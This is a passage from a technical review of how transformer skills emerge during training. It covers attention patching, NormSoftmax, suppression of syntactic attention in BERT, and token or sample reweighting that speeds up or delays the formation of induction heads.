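The team chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, so some improvement was almost certain. But the choice was partly consistent across copying prompts. In the models with 410 million parameters, the sets chosen for different prompts shared an average of 23 percent of their combined members, compared with 5 percent for random sets. Replacing the patterns of 16 random heads would still have been a useful control.

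Patching also does not change the training run. It shows that attention was the main missing part shortly before the jump, usually within 1,000 steps of it, but gives little evidence about the rest of the plateau. The other parts might have been ready for a long time, or might have become ready just before the jump. Patching the same patterns into progressively earlier checkpoints would help distinguish these cases.

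In the matrix-completion model, supplying finished attention weights early did not help. Gopalani and colleagues moved the final key, query and value weights into a checkpoint from step 4,000, about 11,000 steps before the drop, and the error on hidden entries did not improve. The right attention patterns might still have helped, because the moved weights may not have produced them with the older embeddings.

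### Softmax and small gradients

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* that the softmax makes attention slow to learn. They trained vision transformers on images divided into four quarters, two with handwritten digits and two with items of clothing. The model has to name the clothing item at the top right if the digits match, and the one at the bottom left if they don't. The loss depends only on the final answer.

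The transformers learned to recognize clothing and then stayed on a plateau, apparently choosing one of the two items at random. The team could read the identity of both digits from the model's activations, but not which item it should name. The model had the information it needed but had not learned to compare the digits.

A softmax can make this hard to learn because its derivative is small when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. If a token has attention weight s, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at s = 0.01 and at s = 0.99. When the head mostly ignores a token, the gradient that could make it attend to that token more is therefore very small. Before the jump, the gradients for the query and key weights in the first layer were three to ten times smaller than those for the value weights.

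To test this explanation, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the softmax. An ordinary attention head divides its scores by a fixed number, here 8, before applying the softmax. The altered version, called NormSoftmax, divides them by their own standard deviation if that is smaller. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one token scores 1 point higher than another. The ordinary head gives it 1.13 times as much attention, and the altered head gives it 7.4 times as much. (In the vision models, the team actually used the variance, which worked better.)

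The table gives the number of runs that learned the comparison and, in brackets, the average epoch at which they learned it. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In the harder task, the digits and clothing could swap places within each row.

| Model | Main task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 7 of 10 (207) | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 (119) | 0 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 (28) | 3 of 4 (229) |

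The shift on the main task is large, and probably larger than the averages suggest, because the averages leave out the three ordinary runs that had not jumped by the end of training. Those runs would most likely have jumped with more training, since every ordinary model the team trained for 3,000 epochs eventually did.

The middle row is a control in which Hoffmann and colleagues scaled the gradients for the query, key and value weights in each layer to the same size and left the softmax alone. This helped much less than NormSoftmax on the main task and not at all on the harder one, which suggests that small gradients for the queries and keys are not the whole problem. They point out that most of the gradient comes from the clothing, and enlarging it does little to direct attention to the digits. Their results therefore support a problem with learning where to attend more than a simple shortage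 of gradient.

NormSoftmax also made RoBERTa, a masked language model, jump earlier when trained on Wikipedia. It improved the final in-context learning accuracy of a small GPT-2 model trained on labelled handwritten characters.

The model in the moving-window experiments had no softmax and still had a plateau, so the softmax cannot be the only cause of plateaus. It does seem to prolong them, because the plateau was longer when Gopalani and Hu trained the same kind of model with softmax attention. The delay without softmax may arise because even linear attention multiplies a learned query matrix and a learned key matrix. The gradient of each depends on the other, much like the numbers in the product-of-components model.

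### Why the drop is sudden

Gopalani and colleagues objected to the softmax explanation because shortening a plateau does not explain why the loss drops so sharply when the plateau ends. This is a fair criticism of most of the timing results. A small gradient explains slow learning, but by itself it would lead to slow improvement rather than a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Similarly, multiplying attention by 10 or 0.2 changes when the drop happens but does not explain its shape.

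The experiments that supply a complete pattern come closer to an answer, because they change the shape of the learning curve. With the right attention in place, both the moving sums and the linear maps are learned smoothly from the start. Baherwani and colleagues note that the assisted curves look like one of the ordinary jumps. The steepness of a jump may thus be the normal speed at which the rest of the network learns once it can read the right tokens. In an ordinary run, this fast learning comes late because the attention pattern has to form first.

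In the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, improving either attention or the output weights improves the gradient for the other, which plausibly explains why attention itself speeds up. The matrix-completion experiment suggests that this exchange is not always necessary, because the loss still dropped suddenly when only the attention layers were trained. The equations allow for this too. With the output weights fixed, attention grows at a rate proportional to its own square while it is small, which also produces a long wait and then a fast rise. But nobody has shown that the larger models follow these equations closely, and Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn on their tasks.

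### How much of the answer the pattern gives away

Supplying the correct pattern also gives the network part of the solution, and for the linear maps, most of it. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, so identifying the right three takes about 9 bits of information for each output and 146 bits for the whole matrix A. Adding c · A to the scores gives the network all of this information. The network then only has to decide whether an odd number of the indicated bits are 1, using the same rule for every output, so fast learning is not surprising. The result shows that this remaining step is easy, as Baherwani and colleagues also conclude, but it cannot show that the search for A was slow for any reason other than its size.

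The other tasks leave more to learn. In the moving sums, the network still has to learn to add modulo 17. In the cellular automata, it has to work out from the context which of 256 rules produced the sequence. The plateau nearly vanished on these tasks too, so their results are better evidence that attention was the obstacle.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) takes another approach to the problem, comparing the right pattern with less specific help. The task is modular addition, in a setting where the network first memorizes its training examples and generalizes only much later. Encouraging attention to concentrate on a few positions, without specifying which, made the network generalize sooner. Specifying the right positions made it generalize soonest, and a pattern taken from a trained network worked nearly as well as one written by hand. Part of the benefit therefore comes from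 concentrating attention on any few positions, and the rest from choosing the right ones.

NormSoftmax is the most useful comparison because it only exaggerates differences that the head has already begun to make, without indicating any position. The large shift that Hoffmann and colleagues measured therefore cannot come from a leaked solution, though it could come from other effects of changing the softmax in every layer. Together with the frozen-attention runs, which change the shape of the curve but do reveal part of the solution, this result is good evidence that learning where to attend causes the delay in these tasks.

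Plateaus may have other causes. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes one in a model whose attention weights were frozen. The trainable part was a small MLP that converts image features into input for a language model. In all four runs, the loss drifted from about 0.95 to 0.80 and then fell sharply to below 0.2. Once a run left the plateau, its loss reached 0.5 within about 50 steps. The paper's explanation is that the MLP had not yet learned to put the images into a form the frozen model could use.

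This is a counterexample to the idea that plateaus end only when attention weights change. It is weaker evidence against the importance of attention patterns, because frozen weights still produce different patterns when their input changes. As the MLP learned, the keys that the language model computed from the image must have changed. Recording the attention patterns during the drop, or fixing them as Singh and colleagues did, would show whether changes in the patterns contributed to the drop.

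## Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention in a masked language model

Most tasks in the last section have one correct attention pattern, which an experimenter can write down and supply. Ordinary language has no such pattern, but grammar gives a rough guide to which words in a sentence belong together. Chen and colleagues rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically related words during training to find out whether a model needs this attention to learn grammar, or just happens to acquire both at about the same time.

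Their model is BERT, a masked language model. The training program hides 15 percent of the tokens in each text, and BERT predicts them using attention heads that can read from both earlier and later positions. The team trained the 12-layer version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with about 131,000 tokens per step.

### Measuring syntactic attention and grammar

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it modifies, known as its parent. For "The bird builds ugly nests", the parse is:

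| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | bird | determiner |
| bird | builds | subject |
| builds | none | main verb |
| ugly | nests | adjective |
| nests | builds | object |

When BERT has to predict the masked word "nests", the most useful words are "builds" and "ugly", which are grammatically linked to it. In a trained BERT, some attention heads each specialize in one grammatical relation, such as the one between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure.

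They measure syntactic attention with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS). An attention head's prediction for a word's syntactic parent is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. They choose the most accurate head for each type of relation, and UAS is the share of predictions that are correct. They test on 1,000 documents from the Wall Street Journal.

To test grammar itself, they use BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". They hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden tokens. BERT is correct if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total, so guessing would score 50 percent.

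### Two jumps in ordinary training

To date a jump in a measure f, Chen and colleagues find the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the point where the curve speeds up most over an interval Δ. The formula picks out a training step even when the curve has no jump, so one still has to check the curve for a jump.

In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS jumped at the start of this drop, which the paper calls the structure onset, and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to jump during the second part of the drop, and the paper calls this point the capabilities onset.

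The team found the same jumps in two continuous measures, the average attention between related words and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. The difference in log probability would have been a stricter test than the relative probability.

Some evidence also suggests that BERT's representations changed qualitatively. The team estimated the representations' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It fell sharply just before the structure onset, rose between the two onsets and then fell again. This pattern fits a reorganization better than steady improvement, but it does not show what changed.

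The order of the jumps does not show that the second depends on the first. Across 25 public BERT models trained from different seeds, those with higher UAS were no better at grammar. (The reported R² for this comparison is −317, which is impossible for an ordinary line fitted to the same data, so the paper's scatter plot is more useful.) But these models had all finished training, and may all have had enough syntactic attention that more would not help.

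### A loss term for syntactic attention

To change syntactic attention directly, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j), summed over all pairs of a word i and a word j whose parent is i.

L_MLM is the usual loss on hidden tokens, and

γ(i, j) = max α(i, j) + max α(j, i),

where each maximum is over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalizes attention between related words and a negative λ rewards it. An automatic parser supplied the word pairs.

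Suppose the strongest attention from "nests" to "ugly" in any head is 0.6, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3. Then γ is 0.9, and with λ = 0.001, the value used for suppression, the pair adds 0.0009 to the loss. A 512-token sequence may contain 400 such pairs. Assuming that they all have the same γ, that the sum covers the whole sequence, and that L_MLM is an average per hidden token, the penalty would be 0.36 nats, about a fifth of ordinary BERT's loss after 100,000 steps.

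The penalty increases the loss when the network uses one kind of attention, and training determines how the network reduces it. Clamping, by contrast, fixes activations directly.

### Promotion, suppression and release

The team trained BERT with syntactic attention promoted throughout, suppressed throughout, or suppressed only at first, with λ then set to zero. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard errors for loss and BLiMP. The team trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it on them.

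| Condition | Steps | Loss on hidden tokens | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Released at step 3,000 | 100,000 | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.63 |
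| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Released at step 3,000 | 300,000 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 | 0.75 |

Promotion made UAS jump earlier and lowered the loss early in training, but the final loss was much higher. BLiMP accuracy began to jump after UAS did, but before UAS had levelled off.

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP had a clear jump. The loss still dropped sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues call this drop the alternative strategy onset, because BERT seemed to be learning some other way of predicting words.

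The effect of releasing the suppression depended on when it happened:

- Release at step 3,000, before the alternative strategy onset, made the jump in UAS earlier and larger than usual.
- Later releases delayed and weakened the jump. Models released during the alternative transition did worst on every measure.
- After a long enough suppression, UAS never jumped, although these models did better than those released during the transition.

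Models released later had less time to recover by step 100,000, so the team also compared each model 50,000 steps after its release and found the same overall pattern.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that BERT needs syntactic attention for the later jump in grammatical ability, that this attention competes with another strategy, and that briefly suppressing syntactic attention is beneficial. The evidence is stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

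### Is syntactic attention necessary for grammar?

The main evidence for this comes from continuous suppression. BLiMP accuracy was 7 points lower than in ordinary models at 100,000 steps and 13 points lower at 300,000. Each gap is a little under two standard errors, so with only three seeds the size of the effect is uncertain.

The order of the jumps provides further support. Chen and colleagues report that grammar consistently jumped after syntactic attention, even when they changed the timing of the jump in attention. The delayed runs matter most, because grammar is more likely to depend on syntactic attention if it also jumps later when attention is delayed. When a change only makes syntactic attention appear earlier, grammar would still come second even if its own timing stayed the same.

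Aoyama and Wilcox, two of the researchers who studied the timing of induction heads, have since found a similar effect in a different kind of model. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), they applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict the next word. They mainly wanted to explain why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training.

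In the ordinary model, UAS jumped between 16 and 64 million training tokens. With λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, and with λ = 0.01 it hardly rose at all. From about the time of the ordinary model's jump, that model had the best BLiMP scores and the most strongly suppressed model had the worst. The study apparently used one run per setting, but the ordering agrees with the BERT results.

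It is still too strong to call syntactic attention necessary for grammar as a whole. BERT models with suppressed syntactic attention scored well above chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that BERT eventually develops other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. In the ordinary GPT-2 model, BLiMP accuracy started to rise sharply at about 4 million tokens, before syntactic attention appeared, and rose again afterwards. The results support the narrower claim that syntactic attention is important for the later part of the improvement.

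### Competition with another strategy

The best evidence for competition is that the loss dropped earlier under suppression. The suppressed models briefly had a lower loss than the ordinary ones. To find out what these models had learned, Chen and colleagues tested how well they predicted a hidden word from text segments of different lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones. Ordinary models improved on all lengths around the structure onset, though their checkpoints may have been too far apart to reveal an order.

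Suppressed models also paid less attention to nearby words. The team concludes that the alternative strategy relies on the meaning of distant words instead of local grammar.

But the penalty itself may have caused this preference. Three of the four links in "The bird builds ugly nests" are between neighbouring words, so penalizing syntactic attention largely means penalizing attention to neighbours. A model trained this way has to attend to more distant words, whether or not syntactic attention would otherwise have competed with long-range context. A good control would penalize the same number of unrelated word pairs at the same distances. If the early drop in the loss remained, it would have little to do with syntax.

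The poor loss of the promoted models is weaker evidence. A constant reward for attending to related words will pull heads away from more useful words, which would raise the loss even if there were no rival strategy.

The late releases avoid part of this problem, because every model trains on the ordinary loss after release. Syntactic attention still did not rise abruptly, which suggests that the alternative strategy had taken its place, much as recall blocked in-context learning in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. But long suppression might also have left the query and key weights in a state that makes syntactic attention hard to learn. Resetting only those weights at release would help separate the two explanations.

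*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) proposes a similar competition in models ranging from a few layers to production scale. It argues that syntax dominates the gradient early in training and leaves too little for learning deeper dependencies. The paper uses different interventions, including training on written-out reasoning steps, so it makes competition more plausible but doesn't replicate the BERT result.

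### The benefit of brief suppression

Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps lowered the loss at 100,000 steps by 0.02 nats. Chen and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but they chose to end suppression at step 3,000 because doing so gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. Choosing the best of several end times makes a small advantage more likely to appear by chance. BLiMP and GLUE scores hardly changed.

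At 300,000 steps the two losses were equal. The ordinary model's loss fell by 0.22 nats between steps 100,000 and 300,000. If it fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, the advantage of 0.02 nats at step 100,000 was equivalent to about 10,000 steps of training. By step 300,000, a constant 10,000-step lead would lower the loss by less than 0.01 nats, too little to show in the table. The result looks more like a one-time head start than a lasting improvement, and Chen and colleagues also say that the advantage disappears with longer training.

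It is also unclear whether the head start had anything to do with syntax. The learning rate rose over the first 10,000 steps. If it rose linearly, the learning rates of the first 3,000 steps add up to only 450 steps' worth at the full rate, about 3 percent of the total before the usual jump. Such a short intervention may act mainly by changing the weights from which the rest of training starts. Penalizing another kind of attention for 3,000 steps would show whether the type of attention matters.

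### Side effects of the penalty

While λ is not zero, the network has to satisfy two goals at once, so a higher loss on hidden words is unsurprising. General damage could also lower BLiMP accuracy. However, by 300,000 steps the suppressed models had nearly caught up with ordinary ones on GLUE (0.73 against 0.74) but not on BLiMP (0.62 against 0.75). The lasting harm therefore seems to affect grammar more than general language understanding, although GLUE may miss some damage because each model gets further training before the test.

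The penalty also removes more than specialized syntactic heads. Related words are often neighbours, so a head that only attends to the next word gets many parents right by accident. The suppressed GPT-2 models have a UAS of nearly zero, so even this accidental agreement is gone. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from losing ordinary local attention, which a model might use to recognize fixed phrases or words split into several tokens.

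High attention between two words also does not prove that the model uses the relation between them. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested 32 open models and found that how accurately probes recovered parses from a model did not predict its BLiMP score. This agrees with the lack of correlation across BERT seeds, but both results are limited because they compare finished models instead of preventing syntactic structure from forming. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

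### The same method for induction heads

Aoyama and Wilcox used a second penalty to suppress induction heads. They filled the context with repeated copies of a random sequence and penalized the attention that the prefix matching score measures. They used these sequences only to compute the penalty and trained the model to predict words on ordinary text.

Every head's prefix matching score stayed close to zero throughout training, and the in-context learning score was lower than in the ordinary model. This complements the smeared-key experiment, which made induction easier instead of harder.

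The timing of the effect is harder to interpret. At about 64 million tokens, when the ordinary model jumped, the in-context learning scores of the penalized models dipped sharply and briefly became negative. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that copying had begun and triggered the penalty. If so, an induction circuit still started to form at the usual time, but the penalty kept it from forming fully.

### How much text does BERT need?

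In a more recent BERT study, *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) examined whether the jump depends on the amount of text available. Without suppressing any attention, they trained four-layer models on fixed collections of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds for each size. Each model trained on the same sequences repeatedly, with the same tokens hidden each time.

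Syntactic attention appeared sharply once the training collection was large enough. On small collections, the models began to overfit early and never showed an abrupt rise in syntactic attention, even though training continued. Attention to the four most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same collection size. The size needed depended on the learning rate, because the team evaluated each model at the point where it predicted new text best.

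Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model in which heads specialize abruptly as the number of examples grows. In a limiting case, the curvature of the loss at the starting point determines both how much data the heads need to specialize and how long they take. The team therefore suggests that sudden changes during training may reflect a threshold in the amount of data.

This is less likely to explain when the jump occurred in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The largest collection in the newer study contained only about 7.7 million tokens, which was enough for syntactic attention to form. By step 20,000, the larger BERT had processed about 2.6 billion tokens, more than 300 times as many. The models differ in size and training, but this gap suggests that the larger BERT had seen enough text long before it jumped, and that the delay came mainly from how slowly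 it learned to use that text.

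## Reweighting the tokens that teach induction

Chen and colleagues changed how BERT learned by penalizing some of its attention. An experimenter can also leave attention unconstrained and change how much each token counts in the loss. A token with a weight of 4 contributes four times its usual gradient, and one with a weight of 0 contributes none, although the network can still use it as context for later predictions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, chose which tokens to reweight using susceptibility, a measure from physics of how strongly a system responds to a small disturbance.

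### How an attention head responds to its data

An attention head's susceptibility to a token is measured by letting the head's weights drift at random around their trained values while all other weights in the network stay fixed. The drift is biased towards low loss, so the head's weights move furthest in directions that hardly affect the network's predictions. At each moment, φ is the amount by which the overall loss exceeds its value at the trained weights, and the average of φ is the measure of the head's behaviour. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when the training data shift slightly towards the token.

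Measuring this rate does not require training the network again. Up to a constant factor, it follows from how two quantities vary together during the drift:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on the token and L is the average loss over all tokens. If the movements that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by more than average, χ is negative.

The network that Wang and Murfet studied has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLP layers. Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of these 16 numbers that vary most from token to token. The first component accounts for 96 percent of the variation and mostly reflects what the heads' responses have in common.

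The second component accounts for only 2.2 percent, but it has a clear interpretation. One end contains the last pieces of words that the tokenizer splits, and the other contains tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, such as "cat" in the second occurrence of "the cat". In a biomedical abstract, rare technical terms had the most extreme values at this second end, but only from their second appearance onwards.

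The second component also separates the induction circuit from the other heads. *Structural Inference* (2025) reports the same division in four networks trained from different seeds. The division is clean only after rescaling each head's susceptibilities to a common spread. In the raw numbers, the component mainly separates the first layer from the second. Wang and Murfet also point out that the component measures a balance between the induction circuit and the other heads, not the circuit alone.

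### Working backwards from the response

Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row per head and one column per token. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh,

where dh lists the changes in the tokens' weights and dμ lists the resulting changes in the heads' measured behaviour. An experimenter who wants a particular dμ can solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. There are far more tokens than heads, so many reweightings would produce the same response, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest of them.

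A made-up example with two groups of heads and two kinds of token shows how this works.

| Susceptibility | Repeated pairs | Word endings |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other heads | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This matrix is invertible, so its pseudoinverse is its ordinary inverse, which has rows (3, −2) and (−2, 3). To raise the first group's value by 0.1 and lower the second's by 0.1, the experimenter must raise the weight of repeated pairs by 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 and lower the weight of word endings by 0.5. To raise both values by 0.1, the experimenter only needs to raise both weights by 0.1.

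Moving the two groups apart takes a change five times as large as moving them together, because they respond so similarly. The shared direction has a strength of 1 and the opposing direction a strength of 0.2, so the shared direction accounts for 96 percent of the squared response, about the same share as in the real network. Targeting the second component therefore requires large changes to the data, but the equation is reliable only for small changes.

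Wang and Murfet also departed from the formula by changing the weights of repeated pairs but not those of word endings. In the example, raising only the first weight by 0.5 changes the two groups by 0.3 and 0.2, so both move in the same direction. The formula also describes where the network settles, but not how long it takes to get there. It gives a reason to choose these tokens, but predicting whether the circuit will form earlier or later requires a separate argument about learning speed.

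A second experiment by Wang and Murfet shows how the linear approximation can fail. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, using data that a network could also classify perfectly by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They then added examples meant to make the counting solution more complex, meaning that the loss would rise more steeply as the weights moved away from it. The examples instead made both solutions less complex, especially the nesting solution. Training still shifted towards nesting, as intended, but for a different reason than the approximation predicted.

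### Four weights on the same tokens

For the induction experiment, Wang and Murfet used an already trained network to calculate each token's value on the second component, then trained four new networks with each of four weightings. Tokens with values below −2, the strongest repeated pairs, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the weighting. Tokens with values above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights.

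| Weight of strongest pairs | Weight at a value of −1 | Induction heads | Share of second component at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Almost none | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1 | One, sometimes two | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | Earlier and stronger | 2.9% |
| 4 | 2.5 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.2% |

The values in the last column come from one network per weighting. They drop sharply when the weight is 0 but do not rise with the higher weights. Extra weight changed when the circuit formed and how strongly its heads attended to the right token, but did not increase the contrast between the circuit and the other heads.

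Previous-token heads followed the same order, almost disappearing at zero weight and developing earlier at higher weights. Dependence between the parts of the circuit would explain this, because a previous-token head receives much of its useful gradient through the induction head that uses its output. But previous-token heads can also help prediction directly, for example by identifying the last two pieces of a long word, so the reweighted tokens may have trained the two kinds of head separately.

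The side effects were fairly limited. At zero weight, the network's response to word parts, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. On the original data, the zero-weight network had the highest loss and the ordinary network the lowest. Their loss curves separated at about the time the induction circuit normally forms. If zero weight had damaged learning in general, they should have separated sooner. However, Wang and Murfet compared only one network per weighting here, and with a weight of 4 the loss diverged early.

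It is less certain that zero weight prevented the circuit permanently. To save computation, the researchers calculated susceptibilities for only about 4,000 steps of data and repeated these data until about step 20,000. They say the circuit normally forms well before then. However, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which follows the original network, divides the circuit's formation into two stages, the second ending at step 17,500. A delay of a few thousand steps could therefore look like prevention. Some weaker repeated pairs still counted towards the loss, so a later jump would not be surprising.

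### Why more practice brings a skill earlier

The ordered results across four weights (a dose response) are stronger evidence than a comparison of two weights would be. A general disturbance to training would probably not hinder the circuit at a weight of 0 and help it at both 2 and 4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning to predict these tokens drives the formation of induction heads. Higher weights also increase the total gradient, so giving the same weights to randomly chosen tokens would have made the evidence stronger.

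This does not reveal whether the jump is a reorganization. Multiplying a skill's loss by k makes the network learn that skill k times faster, in both the gradual model and the component model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* includes another simple case, a two-layer network without nonlinearities. The strength g with which it has learned a pattern follows

g(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀),

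where s is the strength of the pattern in the data, g₀ is the starting value and τ sets the unit of time. The network reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/g₀ − 1).

The table shows the halfway time in all three models, using s as the weight in the linear network, with τ = 1 and g₀ = 0.001.

| Weight on the skill | Gradual progress, strict score | Two-layer linear network | Three interacting components |
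|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | Never |
| 1 | 3.38 | 3.45 | 99.1 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.90 | 49.6 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 24.8 |

All three models produce the order that Wang and Murfet found. The jump disappears at zero weight even in the gradual model, where nothing reorganizes. The steeper rise at higher weights does not distinguish the models either, since a uniform speed-up would also produce it.

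Measuring when each jump begins could help show whether the reweighted tokens supply all the useful gradient. If they do, the weight multiplied by the time to the jump should be roughly constant. If the product grows with the weight, other tokens probably supply some of the gradient. Wang and Murfet plot the scores during training but do not calculate when each jump begins, so their experiment does not test this. Weights between 0 and 1 would be especially useful for distinguishing a long delay from prevention.

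Reweighting did more than change the speed of learning, because the final heads were also stronger. In the simple models with a fixed target, a faster network follows the same path to the same endpoint. In this experiment, the altered token weights stayed in place until the end of training, so they also changed which predictions counted most toward the final loss.

### Extra weight for 500 steps

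*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* tests whether it matters when extra weight is applied, which it would not if the weight only sped up learning. The experiment used another transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps. In each altered run, the team multiplied the loss on repeated pairs by 4 during one 500-step window. (The paper mentions five such runs but lists six windows.) The unaltered network formed induction heads at around step 7,000.

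| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed or unstable |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Little change in timing |
| Steps 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Earlier, in some cases by around step 5,000 |

Five hundred steps at four times the usual weight give the network as much practice as 2,000 ordinary steps, which puts it 1,500 steps ahead. If it needed 7,000 steps' worth of practice, the heads should have formed at about step 5,500 with any of these windows. The component model predicts the same thing, because after the window its parts are exactly where they would have been 1,500 steps later in an ordinary run. The later windows roughly fit this prediction, but with the early ones the heads formed no sooner, or even later, than they would have without the extra practice.

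This is probably because the same tokens teach a network different things at different times. Early in training, the network can predict repeated words better by learning which words are common or which often follow one another. Extra weight then pushes it further towards these solutions, which may interfere with the matching that induction requires. Once the network has made some progress on the induction circuit, the same gradient strengthens the circuit.

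To predict this change, the team let the weights of the unaltered network drift at random, as in the susceptibility measurement, and recorded whether the losses on different repeated pairs rose and fell together. If the losses move together, learning one pair should help with the others. The correlation between the losses rose slowly for the first 2,000 training steps and then much faster. Giving extra weight to the tokens that teach induction began to help at about the time this faster rise started.

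A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the same example can help at one point in training and hurt at another. A linear network learned the features of various animals and plants, first separating broad categories and then finer ones. Removing "dog" from the data for 100 epochs around epoch 3,000 made the network worse at "cat", because it was learning their shared features from both examples. Removing "dog" for 100 epochs around epoch 6,000 made it better at "cat", because by then it was learning to tell the two apart.

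The language-model runs shared a seed, which makes the comparison between windows much cleaner but does not show that another seed would react the same way. Training can amplify small early changes, so reweighting tokens in an early window might have disrupted this run for reasons unrelated to induction. Giving extra weight to random tokens in the same windows, with several seeds, would test this.

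Wang and Murfet gave repeated pairs extra weight from the first step and still saw induction heads form sooner, which appears to conflict with this result. The two results are compatible if the early harm is smaller than the later benefit. In that case, waiting until about step 3,000 to raise the weight should work better than raising it from the start. Neither study compared the two schedules, and they used different rules to choose tokens. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used a simple rule based on repeated pairs, whereas Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities, and calculating enough of them took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. Testing both rules in the same network would show whether the extra calculation improves the choice of tokens.

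### Deleting and duplicating training samples

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* changes whole training samples instead of single tokens, and uses larger models. The team retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, following the official settings, seeds and data order. For each sample, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight in training would change one induction head's contribution to the right answer on repeated random sequences. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the sample's loss by the gradient of the head's contribution, corrects for the curvature of the loss, and considers only that head's parameters.

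The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included XML files, code, LaTeX and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. For the smallest model, the team selected 100,000 of the roughly one million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. Setting the gradients of these samples to zero delayed or weakened the induction head, while inserting extra copies of them at step 900 made it develop sooner.

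Unlike the token-weight experiments, these had proper controls. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples made little difference. Samples matched to the influential ones for repeated word sequences, variety of tokens and subject matter helped less than the influential ones did, so the effect does not come only from adding obvious repetition.

The altered and unaltered models eventually reached similar scores. Wang and Murfet, by contrast, found stronger heads, probably because they kept the extra weight on throughout training. A temporary change to the data seems to move the jump without changing the head's final strength much.

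Inserting more natural samples, from 12,500 up to 100,000, helped the heads more, and spreading them over steps 900 to 1,400 worked better than inserting them all at once. The team suggests that a concentrated burst disrupts other learning, which would fit the harm from early reweighting. But with artificial samples generated from the same repetitive patterns, a burst worked better at the largest amounts, which the team does not explain.

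In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments, which supports the conclusion of the smeared-key experiment. The team measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the improvement in loss between the first 50 tokens and token 500. However, the reweighted samples could also have taught the network other ways to use repetition, and the team accepts that a hidden common cause is possible. The same concern applies to experiments that mask copied tokens in models with billions of parameters.

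A single head's score can also be misleading in larger models. In one comparison at 160 million parameters, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. A researcher who tracked only that head might have concluded that the data had suppressed induction, when induction had partly shifted to other heads.

### When the data arrive and where they come from

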